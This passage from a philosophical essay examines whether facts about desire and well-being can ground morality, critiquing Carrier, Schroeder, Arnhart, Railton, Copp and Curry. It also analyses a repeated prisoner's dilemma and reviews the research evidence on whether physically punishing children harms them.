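The word "satisfaction" has two meanings here. A desire is satisfied when what a person wants happens, even if they never learn of it. A person is satisfied when they feel content. If Carrier means the first, step 4 is only the claim that people try to get what they most want, which is close to a truism. If he means the second, the claim has content but is probably false. Suppose a mother has to go away for good and must choose between two outcomes. In the first, her daughter thrives but the mother wrongly believes her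 daughter is miserable. In the second, her daughter is miserable but the mother wrongly believes her daughter is thriving. The mother would be more content in the second case, but I expect most mothers would choose the first. Carrier cannot dismiss their choice as ignorant, since they would know all the facts when they made it.

Carrier's argument needs both meanings of "satisfaction". Step 4 is clearly true only if the word means getting what one wants, but steps 5 and 6 rely on it meaning contentment. His examples of what satisfies people are food, company, education, some friends and love, and a society that works. Psychologists could show that people with friends are more content than people without them, but the mother could learn nothing from this about what she ought to do, because contentment is not what she wants most.

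If contentment is the right measure, though, Step 5 is plausible for many choices, but researchers would first have to decide how to weigh contentment now against contentment later. A reader of Rationally Speaking noted that one more drink tonight makes a person happier now and less happy tomorrow, so nobody can say which choice is better without deciding how much tomorrow counts. Researchers could ask people how they make such trade-offs, but different people would presumably give different answers. Carrier accepts that what satisfies people may vary, and says that each person would then have their own moral facts.

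Step 6 is the least controversial. It agrees with the surveys of social motives, in which people everywhere valued family but differed in how much. Such shared needs support advice like "don't cut yourself off from everyone", but they give much less guidance on whether to keep a particular promise to a particular man.

### The charge of egoism

If the moral thing to do is whatever gives me the most satisfying life, morality seems to be egoism, the view that each person ought to serve their own interests. Carrier (2025) makes three replies. He says that if the only true moral facts are egoist, wishing for different ones is pointless, and that religious critics also appeal to self-interest when they talk about heaven, hell or the damage that sin does to the soul. He also distinguishes selfishness from what he calls "self-interested selflessness", caring for others because it serves one's own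 physical and mental well-being.

The first reply assumes the argument has succeeded, but critics offer the egoism as evidence that step 2 is wrong. The second may embarrass some believers, but it doesn't apply to Foot, who appeals to neither heaven nor hell.

The third reply is better, but caring for others "because" it serves one's own well-being could mean two things. Suppose Maria visits a sick neighbour after reading that helping people makes one happier. If a drug made her just as happy, she would stay at home. By Foot's standard she lacks charity, since she wants a gratifying role, not her neighbour's good. Now suppose Maria cares about her neighbour, and is happy afterwards because the neighbour is better. Her happiness then depends on her wanting something other than happiness, as Joseph Butler, an English bishop, argued against egoists in the eighteenth century. She isn't an egoist,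 but then she doesn't visit for the sake of a satisfying life.

Carrier probably means to combine self-interest with concern for others. He says that people need real compassion, "not a mere pretense", to get the benefits, so self-interest gives them a reason to become people who care about others for their own sake. This position is coherent, but it is very close to the one Foot held in the 1950s and has the same problem when acting morally goes against a person's interests. Carrier answers that decent people sometimes get robbed or killed, but that no other way of living carries a lower risk, and he supports this with results from game theory. Foot had made a similar appeal to the value of the general disposition before she changed her mind. Being a person who keeps promises may well be in someone's interest, but keeping a particular promise may still do them more harm than good. An egoist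 can then regret being the sort of person who keeps it.

Carrier also argues that anyone who becomes the sort of person they hate must hate themselves to be consistent. But a thief who hates being robbed need not hate thieves in general. He may only want to be the one who gets away with stealing, and Foot was right that this is not inconsistent.

### Schroeder's theory of reasons

Mark Schroeder, who holds that normative facts are facts about desire, defends a more careful theory in *Slaves of the Passions* (2007), without defining morality as whatever overrides everything else or assuming that everyone has the same supreme aim. In his theory, a fact is a reason for someone to do something if it helps explain why doing it would promote something they desire. In his example, Ronnie loves dancing and Bradley can't stand it. The fact that there will be dancing at tonight's party helps explain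 why going would get Ronnie something he wants, so it is a reason for Ronnie to go but not for Bradley.

Ronnie's reason is that there will be dancing. His desire helps explain why that fact is a reason for him, but he need not think about his own psychology when he decides what to do. Similarly, Maria's reason to visit her neighbour is that the neighbour is ill and alone. She has this reason only because she cares, but the reason is about the neighbour. Schroeder can therefore tie reasons to desires without making them selfish, which Carrier finds difficult.

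One objection is that the theory produces too many reasons. Your car contains iron, and you want to get enough iron, so you seem to have a reason to eat your car. Schroeder accepts that you do, but thinks the reason is so weak that nobody would ever mention it. When people say there is "no reason" to do something, he thinks they mean no reason worth mentioning. He also denies that the strength of a reason matches the strength of the desire behind it. Otherwise, a man who badly wants to hurt his brother would have a strong reason to do so. Schroeder explains a reason's weight by how much weight it is correct to give it in deliberation, and explains "correct" by reasons that everyone who deliberates has. A defender of desire must then show that those shared reasons come from desires, and that the judgement that a desire to be cruel carries little weight doesn't come from some other source.

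The opposite objection is that the theory produces too few reasons. If Katie needs help, that seems to be a reason for anyone to help her, whatever they want. Schroeder replies that a reason can come from desires without depending on a particular one, if any desire would be enough. For example, true beliefs help with almost any project, so even someone who wants only to complete a stamp collection has a reason to find out which stamps are forgeries. Carrier similarly argues, in his replies to readers, that any agent with any desire ought to be rational, since irrational people are worse at getting what they want.

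The argument works well for truth and rationality. It is much harder to extend to Katie, because helping her doesn't obviously benefit the stamp collection. Schroeder's theory allows for reasons that everyone has, but showing that the reason to help Katie is one of them would require explaining how helping her promotes whatever a person happens to want.

Elizabeth Ventham (2023), in *Morality without Categoricity*, accepts that some people lack moral reasons. She argues that only people with moral desires have moral obligations, and that this is less alarming than it sounds because most people want to be good and cannot switch the desire off. Her example is Bren, who ought to go to a protest but has a warm flat and a cat asleep on her lap. Bren finds it hard to stay at home because she still wants to help others. There can also be an objective moral standard that doesn't apply to everyone,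 just as a country's laws exist whether or not a given person is subject to them.

That leaves people such as Marlene, who would rather reorganise her bookshelf than help. If she has no moral desires, Ventham says, she isn't irrational and isn't failing to do what she ought. We can still call her selfish and callous, and mean it as criticism, since people also criticise birds for being noisy and storms for damaging trees. But the comparison with storms concedes too much, because a man who blames Marlene for ignoring him thinks she owed him something, and nobody thinks that of a storm.

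### The psychopath

Psychopaths are the real people closest to Marlene. Psychologists use the term for people with shallow emotions and little empathy or remorse, who are often manipulative and impulsive. Arnhart considers them "moral strangers" and thinks they have no moral obligations. According to Fales, Arnhart explains them in Darwinian terms as free riders, who can do well by preying on others as long as most other people cooperate honestly.

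Ventham's theory has the same result for anyone with no moral desires. She supports it with the case of young children, whom we train to be good before they have any moral reasons of their own. Fales sees the same comparison in Arnhart, who seems to excuse children because they cannot yet reason well enough and psychopaths because they lack the right desires. But the two cases are not very alike, because a toddler who bites his sister doesn't understand what he is doing, whereas an adult psychopath usually knows the rules and can keep them when someone is watching. That difference supports Fales's doubts about Arnhart's conclusion.

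Carrier disagrees with Arnhart for a different reason. He thinks psychopaths want a satisfying life like everyone else but are bad at getting one. Their condition cuts them off from the pleasures of compassion and from rewarding relationships, and drives them to act against their own interests (Carrier 2025). The same moral imperatives therefore apply to them.

He is right that, on average, the evidence points to unhappiness. He cites, among other work, a 2014 study by Ashley Love and Mark Holder and a 2023 meta-analysis by Ana Blasco-Belled and colleagues, both of which link psychopathic traits to lower well-being. But much of this research relies on questionnaires given to students and other members of the public, few of whom are clinical psychopaths, and on what people with manipulative traits say about their own happiness. Psychologists distinguish a cold, fearless side of psychopathy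 from an impulsive, antisocial side. Much of the unhappiness seems to go with impulsiveness, while fearlessness tends to go with low anxiety, so a calm and careful psychopath may be doing quite well.

The averages are also the wrong evidence, because they compare people with psychopathic traits to people without them, while Carrier needs to show that a particular psychopath would be more satisfied if he behaved well. If he can't feel the joys of compassion, they give him no reason to act compassionately, any more than the pleasures of music give a deaf man a reason to buy a piano. A treatment that gave him the capacity might make him happier, which might give him a reason to accept it. Until he has had it, being kind would bring him only outward benefits, such as a good reputation and fewer enemies.

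These benefits are real, and they probably explain why most psychopaths obey the law, as Carrier says. In his view, psychopaths can see that open war with everyone else would end badly for them. Where no agreement is possible, he thinks war is the only rational response on both sides. A psychopath who accepts this has a reason to avoid making enemies, and his neighbours have a reason to protect themselves from him. But he has no such reason to spare someone he can rob undetected, and so far the argument from desire doesn't explain what he owes that person.

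## From one person's good to what people owe each other

Suppose researchers could establish what is good for each person. Ines farms upstream of Tom, and in a dry year she wants to dam the stream to save her maize. Tom needs the same water for his cattle. A hydrologist and a vet might find that the dam would be good for Ines and bad for Tom. Both findings can be true, and so can the hypothetical imperatives that go with them: given what she wants, Ines ought to build the dam, and given what he wants, Tom ought to break it. None of this settles who should have the water. The conclusion that Ines owes Tom a share requires a premise about how his good bears on what she should do.

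Mill passed over this gap when he argued that because each person's happiness is a good to that person, the general happiness is a good to everybody together. The maize is a good to Ines and the cattle are a good to Tom, but it doesn't follow that the two together are a good to either of them. Arnhart looks for the missing premise among the natural desires. Railton finds it in an impartial point of view, Copp in the needs of societies, and the British anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry in the problems people face when they try to cooperate.

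### Sympathy, kin and reciprocity

Arnhart would say that Ines wants more than maize, because her natural desires include attachments to other people. In *The New Darwinian Naturalism in Political Theory*, Arnhart (1998) follows Darwin in treating all wider social feeling as an extension of the bond between parents and children. He also lists a desire for reciprocity, which brings gratitude for benefits, anger at injuries, and guilt at failing to do one's part. If Ines takes all the water, she frustrates some of her own desires as well as Tom's. Darwin explained the word "ought" by the regret a person will feel after letting a passing selfish wish defeat a lasting social desire.

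This may settle the matter between two neighbours who like each other. Slavery is a much harder case, because it satisfies the master's desires by frustrating the slave's. In *Slavery, Southern Conservatism, and Darwinian Natural Right* (2007), Arnhart discusses the Georgia lawyer Thomas Cobb, who in 1858 defended slavery as natural by pointing to ants that capture other ants and live off their labour. Arnhart grants that people share the ants' inclination to exploit others, but he thinks that people, unlike ants, also have a natural inclination to detect exploitation and resist it.

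Arnhart (2015), in *Strauss, Slavery, and Darwinian Natural Right*, states the objection to this as strongly as any of his critics. Masters will say slavery is right because it satisfies their natural desires, and slaves will say it is wrong because it frustrates theirs. A scientist can confirm what both sides say about their desires and still be unable to determine which side is right.

Arnhart replies that masters have opposing desires of their own. If people evolved to feel guilt about one-sided exchanges, masters should feel the injustice of slavery and try to hide it, and Arnhart thinks they did. Southern writers insisted that slaves were happier under white masters, and many of them called Harriet Beecher Stowe's *Uncle Tom's Cabin* (1852) false. Abraham Lincoln observed that even in the South a gentleman would not shake hands with a slave trader. In *Darwinian Conservatism versus Metaphysical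 Conservatism*, an essay for the Intercollegiate Studies Institute, Arnhart adds that humans, unlike some ants, are not adapted to being slaves, so masters have to rule by "force and fraud".

The Southern evidence is suggestive, but it has another possible explanation. By the 1850s abolitionists were attacking slaveholders, who needed a public defence whether or not they felt guilty. Greek slaveholders faced much less criticism and seem to have felt less need to justify themselves. Most Greeks accepted the convention that the victors in a war could enslave their prisoners. The argument has a deeper problem, because it makes the wrongness of slavery depend on the master's feelings. If a master had no guilt to suppress, Arnhart would have to treat him as he treats the psychopath, as a moral stranger with no obligation to stop. Most people would say that such a master still wrongs his slaves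 because of what he does to them.

Arnhart concedes that a master can suppress his sense of injustice by deceiving himself. Some of his religious critics conclude that only God's law can condemn slavery. He answers that Southern clergymen used the Bible to defend slavery, and that Christians on both sides of the Civil War prayed to the same God. This is a good answer to those critics, but it doesn't supply the standard they said was missing. In *Aristotle's Darwinian Ethics (6)*, a reply to John Hare, Arnhart (2010) accepts that some conflicts between natural desires are tragic and that only force or fraud can resolve them. His example is again the Civil War. But the war settled only whether slavery would continue, and a Southern victory would have settled that just as firmly.

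Hume's comparison of moral judgements with judgements of colour gives Arnhart a better argument. A tomato is red if it looks red to people with normal sight in ordinary light, and on this account conduct is wrong if normal people would disapprove of it under standard conditions. The master's approval of slavery then counts for no more than a colour-blind man's opinion of the tomato. But in many societies most free people, with ordinary human feelings, saw slavery every day and did not disapprove. Arnhart has to say that they judged it under the wrong conditions, perhaps because they had a stake in it or didn't see slaves as people like themselves. That is plausible, but it relies again on the impartial observer he needed to sort good desires from bad, and he hasn't derived impartiality from anybody's natural desires.

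Fales objects that Arnhart's morality is partial to kin. Arnhart holds that a strictly impartial morality is impossible for human beings, since the feelings on which obligation depends are strongest within the family and grow weaker towards friends, fellow citizens and strangers. Fales replies that people now depend on one another across the whole world, so intelligent people may see that they can meet their own basic needs only through wider loyalties. He also thinks that fairness appeals to a desire for intellectual coherence, because we recognise that one person's suffering is not in itself more significant than another's.

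The first reply works only for strangers who can affect us. The second is more interesting, but a person can be partial without being incoherent. Ines can admit that Tom's children matter to him exactly as hers matter to her, and conclude that every parent may favour their own. She can't consistently claim that her children's suffering is worse than his children's from everyone's point of view, but she doesn't need to. Many people would also side with Arnhart, at least when a mother feeds her own child first.

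Partiality becomes a serious problem when it combines with a difference in power. Slaveholders usually enslaved foreigners, captives or people of another race, the people for whom Arnhart expects sympathy to be weakest. Like Hume and Darwin, he thinks sympathy can spread, with difficulty, to the whole species, and he cites the growing rejection of slavery as an example. This explains how people might come to condemn slavery, but not what was wrong with it while their sympathies were still narrow.

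### Railton's social point of view

Railton makes impartiality part of what "morally right" means. He defines a person's good by their informed desires, as in the case of Lonnie, the dehydrated traveller. He defines what is right as what people would rationally approve of if they had full and vivid information and counted the interests of everyone affected equally. To compare interests, he imagines asking whether getting water for my cattle would matter more to me if I were Tom than saving my maize would if I were Ines. He assumes that fully informed people would give much the same answer. He doesn't assume that all interests come down to one thing, such as happiness.

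On this account slavery is wrong, whatever the masters feel, because nobody who gave the slaves' interests equal weight would approve of it. But Railton bases the equal weighting on how people use moral language, not on a study of desire. In moral language, the interests of the strongest do not automatically prevail. He also accepts that, as a result, what is rational for one person may not be rational from the social point of view. It can be true that a man ought to be more generous even if generosity would serve neither his aims nor his informed interests.

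Railton argues that rightness in this sense belongs in science because it helps to explain events. If a roof collapses under snow, saying that the rafters ought to have been thicker helps to explain the collapse, because everyone knows what roofs are for. Similarly, Railton thinks that a society that seriously neglects a group's interests has a potential for unrest. The group's members may lose morale or stop respecting authority well before anyone calls the society unjust. When they organise, they push it to give their interests more weight. He cites the rebellions against feudal estates and the movements for religious liberty, the vote and collective bargaining.

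Railton expects moral rules to come closest to impartiality where nearly everyone can harm nearly everyone else and nearly everyone gains from restraint. Rules against violence, theft and promise-breaking apply in these conditions, and people accepted them early and widely. Where power is very unequal, as with slavery, caste and the position of women, he expects progress to be late and unstable. He doesn't claim that history always moves towards justice; plantation slavery in the Americas began late in world history and lasted hundreds of years. A neglected group may be too scattered or too frightened to resist, and its members may have learned to want little. Children and future generations can't organise at all, so they depend on others who care about them.

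Neil Sinclair (2006), in *Two Kinds of Naturalism in Ethics*, argues that Railton's property of wrongness explains none of this. Suppose someone explains the instability of an imaginary country, Arcadia, by saying that its institutions are wrong. Sinclair considers two things this could mean on Railton's theory.

Calling Arcadia's institutions wrong could mean that ideally informed and impartial people would disapprove of them. But such people rarely, if ever, exist, and what they would think can't cause anyone to protest. Alternatively, "wrongness" could name whatever feature of the institutions would make these ideal people disapprove. But there may be many such features with nothing else in common, in which case knowing that one of them was present wouldn't help us predict what would happen.

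Railton's best reply is that the features all involve discounting somebody's interests. Sinclair finds "discounting" ambiguous. If it means leaving interests unsatisfied, it doesn't coincide with wrongness, since even the fairest government has to disappoint some people when interests conflict. If it means failing to consider interests equally, it no longer explains unrest. Sinclair imagines a rich country whose lawmakers think only about high earners but whose laws happen to satisfy everyone, and he sees no reason to expect unrest there. Requiring both conditions doesn't help, because people whose interests go unmet would be just as discontented if lawmakers had considered those interests equally. He concludes that the unmet interests explain the unrest and that their being wrongly unmet adds nothing to the explanation.

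The example of the rich country is not entirely convincing. Many campaigners for women's suffrage lived comfortably and objected to having no say. Sinclair could answer that the law ignored their interest in being heard, so an unmet interest again explains the protest. That seems correct, and it supports his general point. A historian could describe everything that happened in terms of what people wanted and lacked and what power they had, without using Railton's definition of "wrong".

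Sinclair doesn't think this refutes Railton's definition. He suggests that naturalists give up the demand that moral facts explain events such as revolutions. It may be enough that moral facts can explain moral beliefs, as when someone drops a rule he learned from his mother after realising that impartial and informed people would reject it. If Railton took this advice, scientists could still study whether an institution is wrong by his definition, by studying whose interests it serves. But they would have no evidence from the course of history that his definition is right.

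### Copp and the needs of societies

In *Morality, Normativity, and Society* (1995), Copp starts from the society instead of its individual members. To survive, a society needs a population and the means to feed it. It also needs cooperation among its members without too much conflict, and peaceful relations with its neighbours. According to Copp, a moral code is justified for a society if general acceptance of the code would best enable the society to meet such needs, and a moral claim is true if it follows from the justified code. On this view, breaking promises is wrong because a society meets its needs better when its members accept a rule against it.

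Whether Ines must share the stream then depends on which rule about water would serve the whole valley best. Engineers, economists and anthropologists could study this. The theory also removes a difficulty that troubled Arnhart, because the answer doesn't depend on Ines's feelings or on how attached she is to Tom.

Slavery is still a problem for Copp's view. Rome met its needs for centuries with slaves, and a defender of Roman slavery might claim that it served the society as a whole. Copp can reply that the slaves belonged to the society too, so a code that kept them down by force did badly at securing cooperation, and another code would have done better. That may well be true, but it is the wrong kind of reason to condemn slavery, because it appeals to the society's need for harmony and not to each member's need for decent treatment. If the masters found an easy and quiet way of keeping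 order, the case against slavery would weaken, although the slaves would be no better off.

The theory has similar trouble with outsiders. A society needs peace with neighbours who could fight back, but may have no comparable need to be kind to a small and distant people. Copp accepts that different societies may have different justified codes, so two societies could quarrel over a river with no single code to settle the matter.

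Copp distinguishes reasons of morality from reasons of self-interest and denies that any further standard ranks one above the other, so he doesn't claim that the right code gives everyone an overriding reason to obey it. If Ines asks whether she should, all things considered, do what the valley's code requires, Copp thinks the only answer is what she has moral reason to do and what she has self-interested reason to do. This is more candid than Carrier's attempt to make morality and self-interest coincide, but it means Copp can explain what Ines owes Tom and not why she should, all things considered, meet that obligation.

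### Curry and the seven kinds of cooperation

Curry also connects morality with cooperation, but as a theory of why human beings have the morals they do. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, start from the theory of games, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In some games one player's gain is another's loss, while in others both can gain. Curry and his colleagues identify seven kinds of the latter that recur in human life, and they regard morality as the collection of instincts, customs and institutions that solve them. The solutions are:

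- helping relatives
- loyalty to one's group
- returning favours and injuries
- bravery
- deference to superiors
- dividing disputed resources fairly
- respecting what others already possess

Bravery and deference are on the list because rivals can settle a dispute without fighting to the death if they show their strength and the weaker one gives way. If this account of morality is right, people in every society should regard all seven as good.

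To test this, Curry's team used a sample of 60 societies from a large archive of ethnographies. They collected 3,460 paragraphs that the archive had labelled as dealing with ethics or norms, or that contained certain moral words. Trained coders then judged whether each paragraph presented any of the seven kinds of behaviour as good or bad. *Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024) reports that the coders made 962 such judgements, and that the behaviour counted as good in 961 of them. The exception was a people who admired open theft because it displayed dominance. Respect for property appeared as a good in 90 per cent of the societies, helping relatives in 78, group loyalty in 73, reciprocity in 72, deference in 58 and bravery in 53. Fair division appeared in only 15 per cent. Each of the seven was about equally common across six regions of the world.

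The figure for property is useful to Arnhart because the questionnaires on social motives have no scale for it. The figure for fairness may be low because ethnographers didn't write about it, not because people elsewhere thought unfairness was good. But the missing evidence also makes it hard to call fair division a proven universal.

Alfano and colleagues then extended the work to the whole archive, adding 196 societies for a total of 256. Hand-coding so much text was impractical, so they built a dictionary of words associated with observing or violating each of the seven values. They began with 371 entries for the virtues and 148 for the vices, used a database of related words to find more, and removed the unsuitable ones by hand. A program then counted how often these words occurred in each society's ethnographies. They again found most of the seven values in most societies and in every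 region, with small differences by region and by how people got their food. The results for the original 60 societies agreed with the hand-coding.

Counting words is cruder than reading paragraphs. A page with many words about loyalty may describe people who praise it or people who complain that it has disappeared. The results for bravery are also not directly comparable, because the later study counted generosity as part of it. Malik, Youk and colleagues have since built a larger dictionary from the judgements of many volunteers and compared it with rival dictionaries in ten analyses (*The Extended Morality as Cooperation Dictionary (eMACD)*, 2025). This work tests a tool for measuring moral language and adds no new evidence that the values are universal.

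The coders looked for seven kinds of cooperation, so the studies could show that people approve of cooperation but not that morality consists of nothing else. The review *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* includes the criticism that Curry's theory neglects disgust, which seems to lie behind many rules about purity. Curry and colleagues reply that nobody has explained how purity relates to cooperation, but this would be a reason to exclude purity from morality only if morality had to be about cooperation. Ethnographers also learn a society's morals from the people they can question, so a report that a society values obedience may leave out the views of those who have to obey.

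In an article for ProSocial World (2018), Curry concluded that everyone agrees that cooperating and promoting the common good is the right thing to do. Even if everyone does agree, that is a fact about what people believe. To conclude that cooperation really is right, he would need another premise, such as that whatever all societies approve of is right, or that "right" means "cooperative".

His own evidence gives reason to doubt both. Curry and colleagues count revenge as a form of reciprocity and cite surveys in which 48 of 80 cultures prescribe it. In 90 of 168 societies people consider it legitimate for a victim's relatives to take vengeance on the offender's relatives, and in 38 they consider it a duty. The custom may deter murder and so solve a problem of cooperation, but it can also mean killing a man for something his cousin did.

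Curry can still criticise such customs. He holds that cooperation is bad only when it prevents some larger cooperation, as when thieves loyally help each other to rob a bank. A court that punishes only the murderer might serve a larger cooperation than a feud does. But this standard doesn't always protect the weaker side. In the theory of bargaining that Curry uses, people divide a resource in proportion to their power. Ines, who can close the stream, would get most of the water. Deference to the stronger is also one of the seven virtues, so a settlement in which Tom humbly accepts a trickle could solve their problem as well as any other.

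### A repeated prisoner's dilemma

People who ground morality in desire can also use game theory to argue that self-interest supports decent behaviour. Carrier does this when he claims that forgiving reciprocity is always the best policy. We can test his claim with the prisoner's dilemma, the game that theorists use most. Suppose Ada trades grain for Ben's wool every season in sealed sacks, and each can send full measure or short measure. The table shows their payoffs, with Ada's first.

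| | Ben sends full measure | Ben sends short measure |
|---|---|---|
| Ada sends full measure | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Ada sends short measure | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If they trade only once, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. So both cheat and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had been honest.

If Ada and Ben expect to keep trading, Ada can threaten never to deal honestly with him again if he cheats. Let *w* be the weight Ben gives to each season compared with the one before. It is lower if he is impatient or if the trade may end. If he stays honest, he gets 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² and so on, a total of 3/(1 − *w*). If he cheats, he gets 5 once and 1 in every later season, a total of 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). He does at least as well by staying honest when 3 is at least 5(1 − *w*) + *w*, so *w* must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. At a weight of 0.9, honesty is worth 30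 and cheating 14. At 0.4, honesty is worth 5 and cheating about 5.7.

Permanent retaliation is harsh, and Carrier recommends forgiveness. The best-known forgiving rule is tit-for-tat, on which Ada starts honestly and then does whatever Ben did last time. It won the computer tournaments that the American political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980, with these same payoffs. But Ben can now cheat every other season and collect 5, then 0, then 5 again, which beats honesty when *w* is below two-thirds. At a weight of 0.6, Ben does best to be honest with a partner who never forgives and to cheat a partner who plays tit-for-tat. If Ada also overlooks one cheat in three at random, cheating every other season beats honesty at any weight below 1.

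Forgiveness has advantages too. If rain spoils a sack and Ada wrongly thinks that Ben has cheated her, permanent retaliation leaves them both with 1 in every later round. If both played tit-for-tat, they would take turns cheating each other and average 2.5 each, while a little extra forgiveness would bring them back to 3. How much to forgive depends on how often people make mistakes and how ready others are to take advantage.

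The best policy also depends on what other people do. Cheating every time works best against someone who never retaliates. Against someone who always cheats, tit-for-tat does slightly worse than cheating because it loses the first round. At a weight of 0.9, tit-for-tat does better than constant cheating only if more than one in 17 of the people one meets also play it. Axelrod proved that when the future matters enough, no rule is best against every other player. Carrier's claim therefore does not hold in every case, but it is good advice for people who expect to meet again and who live among others willing to reciprocate.

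A free rider does well where those conditions fail. He can move on after each deal, so the future with any one partner has little weight, unless his reputation follows him. He can also cheat in ways that are hard to notice. Suppose Ada retaliates permanently once she catches Ben cheating, but doesn't catch him every time. At a weight of 0.9, Ben does better by cheating every season than by being honest if she catches fewer than one cheat in nine, and a careful psychopath can work this out as well as anyone.

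Self-interest gives people less protection when they can't retaliate effectively. In the game as described, Ada can punish Ben by cutting his gains from 5 to 1. Suppose instead that she is his slave and can cut them only to 4, by working slowly or breaking tools. For honest dealing to be in Ben's interest, the weight he puts on the future would have to be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 4), or 2, but it can't exceed 1. He has no reason of this kind to treat her decently, however far ahead he looks. The same holds whenever her resistance leaves him with more than the 3 he would get from honest dealing, which may help explain why plantation slavery lasted as long as it did even though enslaved people resisted it.

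Repeated dealings can also sustain unfair terms between people who are able to retaliate. Suppose Ben announces that he will cheat every third season, and that Ada must accept this or lose his trade. She would average 2 by accepting and 1 by refusing, so she will accept if she cares enough about the future. Ben averages about 3.7. Neither would gain by breaking the arrangement, and nothing in the game favours equal terms over these.

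In his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume imagined creatures living among us who were rational but too weak to resist us or make us feel the effects of their resentment. He thought that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice. The sympathy Arnhart appeals to could protect such creatures as long as people felt it, while Railton's impartial standard would protect them even if people felt none. But Railton did not derive the requirement to count everyone equally from a study of what people want.

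## Testing a moral claim against outcomes

Railton, Copp and Curry each needed a premise that they had not found by studying desire before they could say what people owe one another. Suppose we grant such a premise, and agree that a practice is wrong if it makes the lives of the people it affects go worse overall. Researchers could then test particular moral claims in five steps:

1. State the claim precisely enough that evidence could count against it.
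2. Name the desires or the parts of well-being that would make the claim true, and say whose they are.
3. Predict how those people would fare with the practice and without it.
4. Estimate the causal effect, which is the difference the practice itself makes, not just the difference between people who follow it and people who don't.
5. Weigh the results, since the practice may help some people and hurt others.

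Epidemiologists and economists routinely do the third and fourth steps. The debate over whether science can settle moral questions is mostly about the second and fifth.

### Peaks and valleys

The best-known defence of such tests is Sam Harris's *The Moral Landscape* (2010). Harris claims that some people have better lives than others, and that the difference depends in a lawful way on the state of their brains and of the world. If both claims are true, there are facts about which actions make lives better, and Harris thinks moral questions are questions about those facts.

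The title of *The Moral Landscape* refers to an imagined map on which every point is a way people could live together, with its own laws, customs and methods of raising children. The height of each point is the well-being of the people who live that way. There may be several peaks, so two very different societies could do equally well, and a society might have to become worse off before it could become better off. At the lowest point, everyone suffers as much as possible for as long as possible. Harris argues that if the word "bad" applies to anything, it applies to that world, and that any step away from it is an improvement.

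Harris appeals to well-being, whereas Arnhart appeals to natural desires. Harris doesn't define well-being exactly and expects its meaning to develop, as the meaning of "health" has. The two views can conflict when a man wants something that will make him miserable, but under both, researchers would look at how people fare.

### A claim about hitting children

One of Harris's examples is physical punishment in schools. When he wrote, 21 American states let teachers hit pupils with a wooden paddle, and he thought it was an empirical question whether pain and public humiliation help children develop well. Most of the research is about parents, so it is easier to test the claim that parents who hit their children as discipline act wrongly.

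Even that claim needs to be more precise. The United Nations Committee on the Rights of the Child counts any punishment that uses force to cause pain or discomfort, "however light", as physical punishment, which covers both a tap on the hand and a beating with a belt. Many researchers study only spanking, or smacking, which usually means hitting a child's bottom with an open hand. The choice of definition affects the results. Larzelere, Cox and Smith (2010), in *Do nonphysical punishments reduce antisocial behavior more than spanking?*, found 14 studies that had followed children over time and allowed for how badly the children behaved at the start. Seven of them had grouped ordinary smacking with harsher treatment, such as shaking a child or hitting it with an object, so they can't show whether a light smack does any harm.

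The desires at stake in smacking are fairly clear. Parents want their children to behave and to do well in life, and children want not to be hurt. Many parents who smack seem to see it only as a means to those ends. The World Health Organization's report *Corporal punishment of children* (2025) describes an American study of 2,200 parents in which 30 per cent agreed with the statement "I spank even though I don't feel okay about it", and 69 per cent said they would use more positive methods if they knew of them.

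If the claim is true, we would expect smacking to fail to produce the good behaviour parents want from it, and to leave children worse off than they would have been without it.

### What the reviews found

The main evidence comes from a meta-analysis by Gershoff and Grogan-Kaylor (2016), *Spanking and child outcomes*, which pooled 111 earlier results covering 160,927 children. They calculated 17 averages for outcomes such as aggression and mental health problems. Thirteen differed from zero by more than chance would explain, and all thirteen linked smacking with a worse outcome. In UT Austin's *Risks of Harm from Spanking Confirmed by Analysis of Five Decades*, Gershoff said that smacking was not linked with more compliance either, immediately or later.

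*The Strength of the Causal Evidence Against Physical Punishment of Children* (Gershoff, Goodman and colleagues, 2018) reports an overall average effect of *d* = 0.33, with a margin of error from 0.29 to 0.38. If scores follow a bell curve, the average smacked child does worse than about 63 per cent of children who were not smacked. Smacking accounts for a little under 3 per cent of the variation in scores between children.

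Five years later, Heilmann, Mehay and colleagues (2021) set a stricter standard in *Physical punishment and child outcomes*, a review in *The Lancet*. They included only studies that had followed children over time and accounted for how the children were doing at the outset. Some of the 69 studies they found had analysed the same children, so they counted each set of data once per outcome, which left 64 results. Physical punishment predicted a worse outcome in 38 (59 per cent) and made no detectable difference in 15, while the other 11 were mixed. None showed an overall benefit, though a few benefits appeared in subgroups.

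The pattern was strongest for aggression and other disruptive behaviour, where 13 of 19 sets of data pointed to harm. It was weaker for anxiety and low mood, where five of ten did, and none of the five studies of helpfulness and social skill found any effect. The review counts results without weighing the size of the effects or samples, and 60 of its 68 articles used American data. Its authors acknowledge both limits.

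Other researchers have since filled part of that gap. *Physical punishment of children* (Heilmann, Holland and colleagues, 2026), an editorial in the *BMJ*, cites a meta-analysis of 189 studies from 92 poorer countries that found the same kinds of harm in every region. *Physical punishment and child outcomes in the UK* (Heilmann, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) relies mainly on a study that has followed about 19,000 British children born between 2000 and 2002, and reports only harmful or neutral links. Children whose parents had hit them repeatedly by the age of seven had lower literacy scores and worse later exam results, but their numeracy scores were no lower.

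WHO concludes that the evidence of risk is overwhelming, and that no study has found a positive effect on children's behaviour, development or well-being. The second claim is stronger than the evidence supports, given the subgroup results in the *Lancet* review. These publications are also not independent of one another, because Gershoff is an author of the meta-analysis, the *Lancet* review and the *BMJ* editorial, and was one of four outside reviewers of the WHO report.

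### Difficult children and worried parents

Older Americans in hospital are about thirty times as likely to die as those at home, according to Larzelere and colleagues, but hospitals do not cause most of those deaths. A correlation between smacking and children's problems can mislead in the same way, because parents smack defiant children more often than placid ones. A poor or exhausted parent may also smack more and have a troubled child for other reasons.

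Nobody can randomly assign babies to parents who hit and parents who don't, so researchers have tried several substitutes for that experiment.

One way to test whether smacking harms children is to compare smacked children with similar children who were not smacked. Researchers did this with data on 12,112 American families, matching children by background and temperament, and found that the smacked children's behaviour worsened more between the ages of five and eight. Studies in Japan and Colombia gave similar results. But researchers can match children only on recorded characteristics, so unrecorded differences could still affect the results.

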